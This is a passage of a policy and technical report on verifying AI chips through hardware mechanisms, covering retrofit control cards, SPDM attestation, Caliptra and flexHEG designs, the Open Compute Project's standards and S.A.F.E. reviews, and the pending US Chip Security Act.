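They would also have to allow for repairs. Meta had 466 interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on 16,000 accelerators, and 78 percent of the unexpected ones came from confirmed hardware problems. If many accelerators share one sealed enclosure, a single failure could force someone to open it. Smaller enclosures avoid this but need a closer fit with each product.

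### An approved control card in practice

Suppose a regulator wants monthly reports on the identity and firmware of the eight accelerators in a server already in use. Each accelerator can sign SPDM measurements, and the server has a slot for a control card. The regulator approves a card based on a published design, such as the one from Cloudflare and Lenovo. The accelerators' baseboard can pass the original signed responses to the card.

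| Stage | Step | Does it rely on the owner? |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | The server maker adapts the card's firmware and BIOS to the server | No, but it relies on the server maker |
| Installation | A technician shuts down the server and swaps the card | Yes, for access and downtime |
| Installation | An inspector seals the card in place | Yes, for access |
| Enrollment | The inspector challenges the card and the eight accelerators and records nine identity keys | Yes, for access and a running server |
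| Enrollment | The accelerators' maker supplies reference values for their firmware | No |
| Reporting | The verifier sends nine fresh random numbers | Yes, because they travel over the owner's network |
| Reporting | The card and the accelerators sign their answers | In part: the owner can switch the server off but can't forge answers without the keys |
| Reporting | The verifier compares the answers with the reference values | No |
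| Failure | The owner explains a missing or wrong answer and fixes the fault | Yes |
| Failure | An inspector visits if the explanation is inadequate | Yes, for access |
| Failure | The regulator imposes a penalty | No, if the law gives it that power |

The retrofit requires the owner's cooperation throughout. During installation and enrollment, the owner could mislead the inspector about which servers exist. Once the keys are on record, the owner can still refuse to report but would find it hard to report falsely about an enrolled accelerator.

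A company with 10,000 accelerators would have 1,250 such servers, which would send 11,250 signed answers a month. If 1 percent of the servers failed to answer each month for innocent reasons, the regulator would have 12 or 13 cases to follow up. It could manage that number if it had staff who could distinguish evasion from hardware faults such as a dead power supply.

Challenges at random times would make it riskier to switch firmware between reports. Suppose the verifier picks a random moment each month and the owner runs unapproved firmware for 10 days out of every 30. Each challenge then has a one-in-three chance of detecting it, and the chance of at least one detection in six months is about 91 percent. The deadline for answering has to be shorter than the time needed to restore the approved firmware, or the owner could restore it after receiving the challenge.

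Even if everything works, the regulator learns which firmware the eight accelerators run but not what they compute.

The new card in this example may not be necessary. The accelerators sign their own answers, so the regulator doesn't need to trust whatever relays them. If the server's existing BMC can relay SPDM challenges, perhaps after a firmware update, the regulator could use that, even if it is soldered to the board. A new card makes more sense if the existing BMC can't relay challenges, or if the regulator wants to cut the host board's power when a license expires or to add a guard chip whose rules the owner can't change.

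### How much of the deployed fleet a card could reach

Without a public inventory of control cards, any estimate of coverage has to start from assumptions. The simplest method is to multiply three shares: accelerators in servers with a card slot, those among them that can attest, and those among the remainder whose owners enroll. With illustrative shares of 40, 60 and 70 percent:

0.40 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.168

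Coverage would be about 17 percent, even though two of the three shares are more than half. The next table applies this case and some variations to a worldwide stock of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses. All the percentages in the table are invented.

| Assumption | Has a slot | Can attest | Owner enrolls | Coverage | Chips covered |
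|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 40% | 60% | 70% | 17% | 3.4 million |
| Enrollment is mandatory | 40% | 60% | 95% | 23% | 4.6 million |
| Servers with slots have newer accelerators | 40% | 90% | 70% | 25% | 5.1 million |
| Existing BMCs can relay challenges, so no slot is needed | Not needed | 60% | 70% | 42% | 8.5 million |

Under these assumptions, doing without the new card increases coverage more than making enrollment mandatory does. As the third case shows, the shares have to be measured together, because a server new enough to have a card slot probably also has accelerators that can attest. Multiplying fleet-wide averages could therefore give too low a figure.

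Coverage is a poor measure of effectiveness if the owners who enroll are the ones least likely to cheat. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Even if every traced company enrolled all its chips, coverage would be only 78 percent.

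The paper divides enforcement into three problems: keeping monitored facilities from breaking the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden facilities to fail first as dangerous AI systems need less computing power, because small data centers are hard to tell apart from ordinary buildings. Control cards and attestation help mainly with monitored facilities and, to a lesser extent, with a register of new chips.

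### Firmware, card, board or new silicon

The word "retrofit" can cover changes of very different difficulty:

| Change | What it could add | Who has to cooperate | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware update | Reports from existing sensors and roots of trust, or a license check | Whoever signs the firmware | Security depends on the hardware already there |
| Card change | A new BMC and guard chip, or a network card that monitors traffic | The owner and usually the server maker | The owner can change the card again |
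| Board change | An accelerator baseboard with an independent power sensor and cutoff | The accelerator maker, server maker and owner | Cost and downtime |
| New silicon | A reliable operation counter or an interlock inside the accelerator | The accelerator maker | Existing accelerators do not benefit |

Petrie and Aarne consider firmware and software the fastest to deploy. They suggest that firmware on existing accelerators could require occasional authorization from the manufacturer or a regulator. Ansari describes a version in which the accelerator drops to 1 percent of its normal performance when its license expires. Such an update might reach more machines than any new card, but the accelerator manufacturers would have to write and sign it.

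Petrie and Aarne list three advantages of the DC-SCM card: operators can replace it easily, it already receives information such as power use, and changing it is unlikely to slow the accelerators. They also report that NVIDIA's NVL72 rack mostly follows the standard, with a slightly smaller card that has the same electrical interfaces. The card could therefore remain useful as AI systems move from eight-accelerator servers to whole racks.

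The main reported weakness of a card off the main data path is that an attacker can more easily falsify the readings it receives. The card might be able to read the accelerator's memory over PCI Express, but those reads may pass through several other components, any of which could alter them. NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode also blocks such access by outside devices.

For these reasons, Petrie and Aarne prefer to modify the network card, which carries traffic between servers. The card is also replaceable, and it can monitor or block data directly instead of relying on reports about that data. However, accelerators in the same NVL72 rack exchange data through separate NVLink switches, so the network card could not monitor that traffic. Large cloud companies have also built their own network hardware, which would be costly to replace.

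New silicon would take longest. Petrie and Aarne estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers begin serious work until accelerators without the new functions are no longer useful for the most advanced AI development. They had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, but *The Open-Weight Paradox* (April 2026) noted that governance built fully into chips was still unavailable for most hardware.

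### From Caliptra to a guarantee processor

The secure processor in a flexHEG system, called the guarantee processor, would monitor the accelerator and check whether its work followed the rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests creating an open design for this processor by extending Caliptra or OpenTitan, an open design for a separate security chip. It recommends making the new design suitable for existing chips and servers wherever possible. It also suggests that companies publish the designs of security processors they already use, such as the one in NVIDIA's GPUs.

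Caliptra would be a good starting point for the guarantee processor's identity, secure boot and signatures, but most of the governance work would be new. Petrie and Aarne would like the processor to be fast enough to double-check one of the 192 main computing units in an NVIDIA Blackwell chip. That is about half a percent of the chip's computing power, far more than a small block for startup security needs. They estimate that designing an open guarantee processor would take 10 to 40 person-years. The full program, including the enclosure and the software for checking workloads, would cost $10 million to $100 million.

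Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) also consider simpler options in an earlier flexHEG report, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, such as a bolt-on device that monitors power use, or new firmware for existing accelerators combined with a tamper-evident enclosure. These would support fewer rules but could be ready sooner. They also warn that a separate guarantee processor creates a supply-chain risk, because someone could divert accelerators before the factory adds the processor. Pairing each accelerator cryptographically with one processor would reduce that risk, but it needs the accelerator maker's help.

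### Which owners it would have to stop

How much security the retrofit needs depends on who might try to evade it. Ansari rates 20 governance mechanisms on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Physical inspection is the only verification method in the top category. Remote attestation that builds on existing commercial hardware comes next, as "near-term", but attestation that could withstand a hostile government holding the hardware still "requires R&D". The approved card falls between these two cases because it has the attestation messages but lacks resistance to a determined owner.

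Ansari also distinguishes three kinds of adversary. Commercial companies would mostly look for flaws in firmware or disguise their workloads. Secure boot and signed firmware can make the firmware attacks much harder. Well-funded groups in permissive countries could also attack selected chips physically, for example by measuring their power use to extract keys. Governments could open and edit individual chips in specialized laboratories, but doing so for thousands of chips would be impractical. Ansari sees a more serious threat in the possibility that a government might insert a flaw during design or manufacture, which would affect every copy of the chip.

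The OCP standards match the first of these threats best. That could be enough for a domestic rule on large companies, whose employees might report a secret effort to evade it. Petrie and Aarne make a similar argument, although they note that dozens of Volkswagen employees helped the company cheat on emissions tests.

Ansari's approach relies on evidence of tampering, and a treaty would need more physical checks to find it. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements. Seven included on-site inspectors, and four included on-chip verification mechanisms.

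### The case for a shared base

With a shared design such as Caliptra, a regulator can study one root of trust instead of a different one for each manufacturer. A governance feature that used the design's standard functions would need less custom work for each supplier. Countries that distrust a manufacturer could also examine the same published code.

Open code makes it easier for outsiders to find mistakes, and AI has reduced the effort this takes. MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026), in *Mjolnir*, used AI agents to examine Caliptra, OpenTitan and OpenPRoT. The projects' maintainers confirmed 64 previously unknown security-relevant bugs. The same system now checks proposed changes in three root-of-trust projects and scanned more than 800 changes in four months. Each correction can benefit every company that uses the code.

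But those 64 findings also show how much can go wrong in a shared design. MacDonald and colleagues point out that flaws in a chip's permanent startup code or circuits remain in every device after manufacture. If all the major accelerators used the same flawed block, one attack might work on most of the world's AI hardware.

Using several designs is the usual protection against one flaw exposing a whole fleet, but it helps a regulator less than it helps a cloud company. Suppose five manufacturers each have their own root of trust, and each design independently has a 20 percent chance of containing a serious flaw that nobody can repair. The chance that all five are flawed is 0.03 percent, but the chance that at least one is flawed is 67 percent. An owner who wants to cheat needs only one flawed design, and can buy that manufacturer's accelerators. A single shared design with a 5 percent chance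 of such a flaw would expose the whole fleet if it failed, but it would be much less likely to give the owner any way to cheat. These numbers are invented, and the 5 percent figure assumes that sharing a design leads to better audits.

A regulator could combine the two approaches. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and acting only when at least two agree. An owner would then have to defeat two designs in the same machine. This would cost more, and a single malicious processor might still be able to sabotage the accelerator.

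The optional features in DC-SCM and OAM weaken the case for a shared base, because a regulator that made any of them mandatory would exclude some existing machines. Owner-held keys also make a shared audit less useful, since the owner can replace the audited firmware. Requiring a second signature would solve this for new devices, and for older ones whose hardware supports it.

### Surveillance and misuse

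The shared standards would support surveillance as well as governance. O'Gara and colleagues warn that governments could use governance mechanisms to monitor citizens and suppress legitimate activity, and that companies could lose trade secrets. A function that can disable accelerators is even more dangerous, because a government or a thief with the right keys could shut down much of another country's AI industry. Ansari thinks many countries would reject remote shutdown for this reason, especially while a few states control chip production.

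Petrie and colleagues tried to address these objections in their design. Their guarantee processor would never send out information unless the owner had reviewed and approved it, and it could work without an internet connection. It would check the rules locally, so it might report only that a model used less than a certain amount of computation, not how the developer trained it. A quorum of countries would have to approve new rules. If later rules became too restrictive, owners could return permanently to a basic set, such as a limit on cluster size.

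Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that if someone finds a flaw in the permanent basic rules, nobody can fix it without the users' cooperation.

The approved card in the monthly example raises fewer of these concerns. It reports identities and firmware hashes, not models or training data, and it does not need the power to turn anything off. If its reporting software were open and the owner could inspect every message, the owner could confirm that the card sent nothing else. The regulator would still have to protect its register of who owns which accelerators. With no automatic way to stop a company that broke the rules, it would also have to rely on inspections and legal penalties.

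## The Open Compute Project as a place to set governance requirements

Engineers could close some gaps in the shared standards by revising them. For example, the draft of OAM 2.0 recommends but does not require attestation, and OCP's secure boot rules recognize only the manufacturer and the owner as signers. OCP is the obvious place to change both, because the companies that build AI servers already work there with the companies that buy them. But OCP cannot make anyone follow its specifications, and server owners would help write the rules that constrain them. A government would therefore have to decide what owners must prove, though it could leave much of the technical detail to OCP.

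### How a specification comes about

OCP does its technical work in projects on subjects such as servers, storage and security. Each project has a seat on an Incubation Committee, which steers OCP's strategy and approves new projects (Lagar-Cavilla, 2022, *Setting the Security Standard for OCP Hardware*). Paid staff run the foundation. In 2022, Meta, Microsoft, Google and Intel held four of the seven seats on its board, and individuals held the other three. Engineers from Google and Microsoft led the security project.

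A company can bring the Open Compute Project (OCP) a finished design or ask the staff to find partners for an early idea. OCP's *Design Specification Template v1.3* distinguishes a base specification, which sets common requirements, from a design specification, which adds the detail needed for a product. Companies may work out a design specification under a private nondisclosure agreement, but the document they submit cannot contain confidential material. A matching product should typically be available within 180 days of approval.

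Contributors license a specification for others to use under one of two agreements, one from OCP and the other from the Open Web Foundation. These agreements do not bind companies that did not sign them. OCP warns that such companies may hold rights over the technology, and it does not take responsibility for identifying them. A regulator would have to check for these rights before making a specification mandatory, because manufacturers could then no longer avoid a patented method by ignoring the specification.

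The contributors then present the specification to a project group, get approval from the project's leaders and submit it through OCP's contribution portal. A checklist for the Incubation Committee records each step. The specification must also satisfy OCP's sustainability principle and at least three of its other four principles, which are openness, efficiency, impact and scale.

A governance function would fit badly with OCP's openness principle. OCP measures openness by how easily a third party can build, modify or personalize a device, including its firmware. But a reporting function is useful to a regulator only if the owner cannot modify it. Supporters could point out that the sustainability principle includes "fostering positive societal impacts", and that a proposal can pass without meeting the openness principle. However, the committee also considers whether a contributor's past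 conduct fits all five principles, so a proposal that did not meet the openness principle might still face resistance.

If a proposal got that far, the template's security section would be the natural place for its requirements. That section already covers the measurements a device must take, the attestation protocols it must support and the acceptable ways to install its keys. It also uses "recommended" to mean recommended now but required by a stated future date. A specification could therefore recommend signed measurements in 2027 and require them from 2029, giving chip makers time to change their designs.

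Once OCP has approved a specification, suppliers can seek recognition for products that follow it. A hardware product must comply fully with the base and design requirements to earn the "OCP Inspired" label. The label doesn't show whether a product has optional features, so a regulator could rely on it only if the specification made the governance functions mandatory.

### Who can change Caliptra

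Caliptra has its own decision-making process at the CHIPS Alliance. Major changes need three-quarters of the votes of the four founders (AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA). If each founder has one vote, any two can block a major change. According to the CHIPS Alliance, the founders also set the project's rules and control its trademark.

If these four companies treated the change as major, a regulator that wanted a third signature on Caliptra's firmware, or a credential for the unused certificate slot, would have to persuade at least three of them. All four make or buy AI accelerators, so a governance rule would probably apply to them too.

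The founders also have a technical reason to refuse. In interviews for SemiAnalysis's *Caliptra – First Open-Source Silicon Going Into All Datacenter Chips* (2022), AMD's Hemaprabhu Jayanna said that Caliptra was "not a landing pad for vendor 'value adds'", and Microsoft's Bryan Kelly complained that good security technologies often get worse as managers add other functions inside the protected area. Kelly's concern is reasonable, since every addition gives attackers more code to examine. It applies much less to a new certificate slot than to a function that monitors workloads, so a regulator would do better to ask for small changes to Caliptra and for larger functions to go elsewhere in the chip.

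The license lets a company copy Caliptra's code and add a governance function without the founders' consent. But the modified version might not qualify for the trademark, and outside experts would have to review it separately, so the regulator would lose some of the benefit of a shared design.

### How buyers give a specification force

Chip makers have a strong reason to follow a voluntary specification when large customers put it in their purchasing contracts. A chip maker that wants to sell to Microsoft or Google has to meet their requirements, and it is cheaper to build one version for everyone. OCP's template gives the network-card standard NIC 3.0 as an example of a specification with wide influence. More than 12 companies helped write it, adopted it or supplied products that conformed to it.

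Caliptra seemed likely to spread in the same way. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research newsletter, spoke to several engineers at OCP's 2022 summit and concluded that Microsoft and Google would require a root of trust based on Caliptra in every processor, network chip, and storage or memory controller supplied to their data centers. The two companies aimed to have Caliptra in their own chips in 2024, and AMD aimed to follow soon afterward.

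Four years later, public evidence only partly supports this report. Microsoft counts Caliptra as part of Azure's security architecture, but neither Microsoft nor Google appears to have published a purchasing rule that requires it, and neither has publicly named a processor or accelerator of its own that contains it. The 2024 target was probably too early, because the project finished version 1.0 only in February 2024 and chips take years to design. The companies may still require Caliptra in private contracts.

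Even a firm purchasing rule would give a regulator only part of what it needs. Cloud companies want attestation for their own security and can use their contracts to require it in the chips they buy. But those contracts do not oblige them to let a regulator request attestations from the chips.

A dominant seller can instead pressure its buyers. On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialize in AI computing) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the aim is to help prevent smuggling. NVIDIA had earlier presented its GPU-tracking software as optional, and it announced the new requirement without waiting for an OCP specification or a law.

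A regulator could start using NVIDIA's software quickly, but it covers only NVIDIA's products, and NVIDIA controls it and could change it or exempt a customer. A shared specification would let a regulator set the same requirements for every chip maker, and outsiders could test the software against it.

### From badges to S.A.F.E. reviews

OCP first planned to show buyers how secure a product was with three badges. In its 2020 announcement of the root-of-trust specifications, the Open Compute Project expected to introduce them during 2021 and update the criteria every year:

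| Badge | Technical requirement | Openness requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Bronze | All mandatory secure boot and attestation features | A statement of which threats the product addresses |
| Silver | Bronze, plus platform recovery | Willingness to open parts of the design |
| Gold | Silver, plus the optional features in OCP's specifications | Fully open root-of-trust firmware |

By 2022 OCP had dropped the plan because, according to Lagar-Cavilla, nobody wanted anything but gold and one set of criteria did not suit every kind of device. OCP instead required each specification to include a security section, so that engineers could adapt the requirements to the product. A regulator that graded AI servers might run into the same problem, because suppliers would have little reason to advertise a bronze product. A single minimum standard for each type of device would avoid that problem.

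The badges would have relied heavily on vendors' claims about their own products. In 2023 OCP launched an outside review program, the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.). The Open Compute Project's *OCP S.A.F.E. Program* explains that data-center devices run updatable firmware whose origin and quality need strong assurance. Before the program, each large customer might ask for its own review of the same device. Under S.A.F.E., the vendor hires one approved security company and can show the result to all its customers.

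According to NCC Group, one of the approved reviewers, the reviewer analyzes the threats to the device, looks for flaws and gives the vendor a detailed report with suggested fixes. The vendor makes the fixes and asks for a retest. The reviewer then updates the detailed report and, if the vendor wants one, writes a short version for publication.

An OCP S.A.F.E. review can cover hardware as well as firmware. IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Cybersecurity Services* (2026) recommends the deepest examination for parts such as the root of trust and the circuits that handle long-term secrets. Ideally, reviewers read the hardware code, measure the chip's physical emissions to look for leaked secrets, and induce faults to try to make it skip checks. These reviews would be especially valuable to a regulator because a determined owner could use the same methods to attack an accelerator.

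The short report is a signed, machine-readable file. According to IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Assessments*, it identifies the vendor, the device and the hash of the firmware version. It gives most findings a severity score, but findings from the deepest hardware reviews get a JIL rating, based on the time, skill and equipment an attack needs. The file uses the CoRIM format, which verifiers already use for reference values. A regulator's verifier could therefore look for a S.A.F.E. report that matches an accelerator's firmware hash and flag the accelerator if there was none. The next firmware update would change the hash, so the vendor would need another review to keep the accelerator from being flagged.

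Two features of the program limit its value to a regulator. First, the vendor controls publication. It can delay the short report until it has fixed the flaws, or never publish it, and it can share sensitive findings with cloud customers under a nondisclosure agreement. These rules encourage vendors to take part, but they may keep the worst results out of the public record. Second, a vendor earns the program's endorsement by publishing the report, so a device could apparently be endorsed even if its report listed unsolved problems. A regulator would need to read the scores and set its own limits.

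There seems to be no public total of completed reviews. Counting the published reports would give only a minimum, since vendors can keep theirs private. One early report is a 2023 threat analysis of SK hynix's PE9x10. The CHIPS Alliance also states that reviewers have examined Caliptra's hardware code, permanent startup code and firmware. OCP lists approved devices on its online marketplace, but a regulator would want the full number of reviews by device type before relying on the program for accelerators.

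The program's leaders also work for buyers. The Open Compute Project lists two people from Google and one from Microsoft as contacts. Both companies want honest reviews of the parts they buy, so their influence probably makes the program stricter with chip makers. They have less reason to want a strict review of their own BMC firmware, which might contain a function that reports on them.

Until recently, S.A.F.E. also lacked detailed requirements to review against. S.O.L.I.D., OCP's security baseline from January 2026, now supplies them for each type of device. According to Semiconductor Engineering, engineers design to S.O.L.I.D. and reviewers check the result through S.A.F.E. A governance version could also use two documents, one setting requirements for a regulator's access and the other describing how reviewers should test for them.

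### OCP's strengths and weaknesses as a venue

OCP's main strength is that its members design whole servers. Lagar-Cavilla calls it the only industry body "where system architecture comes together". Other organizations define the messages, keys or algorithms, while OCP's groups decide how the processor, control card and accelerator use them. For instance, a rule that made an accelerator refuse an unfamiliar control card would need agreement among several kinds of supplier, all of which attend the same OCP meetings.

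Anyone can read the Open Compute Project's approved specifications, so a foreign government or a civil-liberties group could check what a governance function reports. The project's security group meets weekly and sets aside time to discuss the security sections of new proposals, so a regulator's engineers could raise objections before a design was final.

OCP works faster when its members want the result more. The first OAM specification reached version 1.0 about four months after Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu contributed it. S.A.F.E. took about two years, from a first draft in 2021 to version 1.0 in September 2023, according to the Open Compute Project's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2023). A governance specification would have fewer enthusiastic backers than either.

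The companies' public statements may understate what they can do. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which NVIDIA belongs, called proposed chip-tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But NVIDIA representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). This account comes from Foster, who is a cosponsor of the bill. NVIDIA put nothing in writing and did not respond to a request for confirmation. Its decision to require Fleet Intelligence less than three weeks later makes the account more plausible. A regulator that asked only an industry body what was feasible might get too cautious an answer.

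Competition law generally allows rivals to agree on a technical standard, but a joint decision by OCP members to boycott suppliers or customers that ignored it could be illegal. Each cloud company can set its own purchasing rules with much less legal risk. If governments wanted the whole industry to refuse noncompliant chips, they would need to pass a law rather than rely on an agreement among OCP members.

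OCP also includes companies from rival states, such as the Chinese company Baidu, one of the three contributors of the first OAM specification. This is awkward if the purpose is to enforce US export controls against China, since Chinese engineers could help shape the methods meant to detect smuggling. It would be an advantage for a treaty that included China, because both sides could examine the same design from the start.

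US export law permits much of this cooperation. Its controls generally do not cover published technical information, including finished OCP specifications. The Commerce Department also lets companies share some less sensitive technology with blacklisted firms for work on standards that will be published. But a US chip maker might need an export license to give a Chinese partner unpublished details of an advanced accelerator while drafting a design specification, even if the final document left those details out. A governance specification would be easier to write if it described only the accelerator's external behavior, such as how it responds to a challenge.

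OCP does not appear to have taken a public position on AI chip governance or on checking where chips are. Its closest technical work concerns device identity. For OCP's October 2026 summit, the CHIPS Alliance listed nine sessions related to its own projects, on subjects such as certificates, key distribution and management connections. None of the session descriptions mentions location checks or export controls.

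### Chip-security legislation in December 2026

The US Congress is close to requiring chip security mechanisms that OCP's members have not chosen to standardize. Representative Bill Huizenga and a bipartisan group of cosponsors introduced the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) in May 2025. Its official title calls for the Secretary of Commerce to issue standards for these mechanisms. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on March 26, 2026.

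By early December, the bill was likely to be added to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that congressional leaders had agreed to add it along with two other bills, and that Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed on December 3. As of December 4, the combined bill was not yet law and its final text was still to come.

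The other two bills mainly restrict trade. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of NVIDIA's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and address Chinese companies' remote use of chips in other countries. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips. An attestation standard would be less useful for either bill than for the Chip Security Act.

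The most detailed recent version of the Chip Security Act is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Huizenga offered for the House defense bill in June. It cites no industry standard, whether from OCP or anyone else. Instead, it would give the Commerce Department a timetable that starts when the law takes effect:

| Deadline | Action |
|---|---|
| 210 days | Report to Congress on feasible mechanisms and their costs |
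| 270 days | Publish proposed rules |
| One year | Publish final rules and require a mechanism on exported AI chips |
| Two years, then yearly for three years | Report on possible improvements |

The mechanism must allow reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted the product. It could be an on-site audit, a periodic attestation or a location check that exchanges signals with a trusted server at a known place. "Attestation" here means a company's statement that it can account for its chips, not a cryptographic report from the chip. A US cloud company might therefore satisfy the law with paperwork if it convinced the department that it kept secure control of the hardware.

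The June text also states that it does not direct the department to require a kill switch or location checks that involve physical changes to hardware, or to impose any requirement on chips in the United States. Because its requirements apply when someone exports or transfers a product, it would also not cover many servers already installed abroad. The text is therefore a poor legal basis for the approved control card, which would physically change the server. It fits a firmware update much better, especially one that a chip maker installs before export.

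Commerce would still have reason to use existing standards. The Congressional Budget Office expects the version of the bill that the House committee approved to create work for 10 more full-time employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031 (*H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act*, 2026). These employees would also process licenses and look for unlicensed exporters, so they would have little time to design protocols. The June text requires the department to consult chip companies and experts in firmware and hardware security, and OCP's members could use those consultations to recommend SPDM and Caliptra.

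The Commerce Department would have to fill at least one technical gap. SPDM's signing times are too long and variable for precise location checks, so a rule based on such checks would need another protocol or a strict limit on response time. A year would be a tight deadline for OCP to agree on either, though NVIDIA's claim to Foster suggests that at least one supplier could offer its own method. If that method came first, Commerce might end up approving several proprietary systems instead of one shared standard.

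### Dividing the work among several bodies

A regulator does not have to choose OCP for everything. The main alternatives already supply parts of the system:

| Body | Existing contribution | Advantage for governance | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCP | Server designs, security requirements and S.A.F.E. reviews | Buyers and suppliers can change whole servers together | Owners help write voluntary rules |
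| NIST | Firmware resiliency guidelines and cryptographic standards | A public agency whose standards laws and contracts can cite | An American agency, with less control over server design |
| DMTF | SPDM, PLDM and Redfish | One change can reach many kinds of device | Defines messages, not who must answer them |
| Trusted Computing Group | The TPM and DICE | Expertise in keys and device identity | Its standards do not cover how accelerators are used |
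| International body | ISO/IEC has published SPDM as an international standard | More acceptable to countries that distrust US agencies | Needs agreement among rival states |

OCP's work already moves between these bodies. Its method for certifying a new device key began as an OCP specification, and OCP is now trying to get it into DMTF's SPDM 1.5. NIST's standards also influence OCP's members. The CHIPS Alliance's summit program includes a talk by Samsung engineers on adapting L.O.C.K., Caliptra's system for storage keys, to the federal standard for cryptographic hardware because regulatory expectations are tightening. NIST could influence that design without a seat at OCP because customers wanted products that met the federal standard and suppliers adapted.

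The same approach could work for AI servers. Commerce, or a similar agency elsewhere, would decide which chips must answer challenges, who may send them and what happens if an owner refuses. NIST could turn those decisions into testable security requirements. DMTF would add any missing messages, and OCP would specify how accelerators, baseboards and control cards carry them. Reviewers could then test products through S.A.F.E., which would have to change so that the regulator receives the full report whether or not the vendor publishes it.

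The legal rule should cite a particular version of each OCP specification. If it required compliance with the latest version, the regulated companies could weaken the rule by editing the specification. Citing a fixed version prevents this, but the agency then has to review each update, including urgent security fixes, and decide whether to adopt it.

For an international agreement, ISO/IEC could publish the technical standard, as it has done with SPDM, but it would not inspect data centers or punish violations. The participating countries would need a separate body to do that, with its own keys and inspectors. OCP could still supply the hardware designs. Countries that distrusted OCP's American members could examine the published specifications and choose their own reviewers, but they would need a way to check that the chips they received matched the designs.
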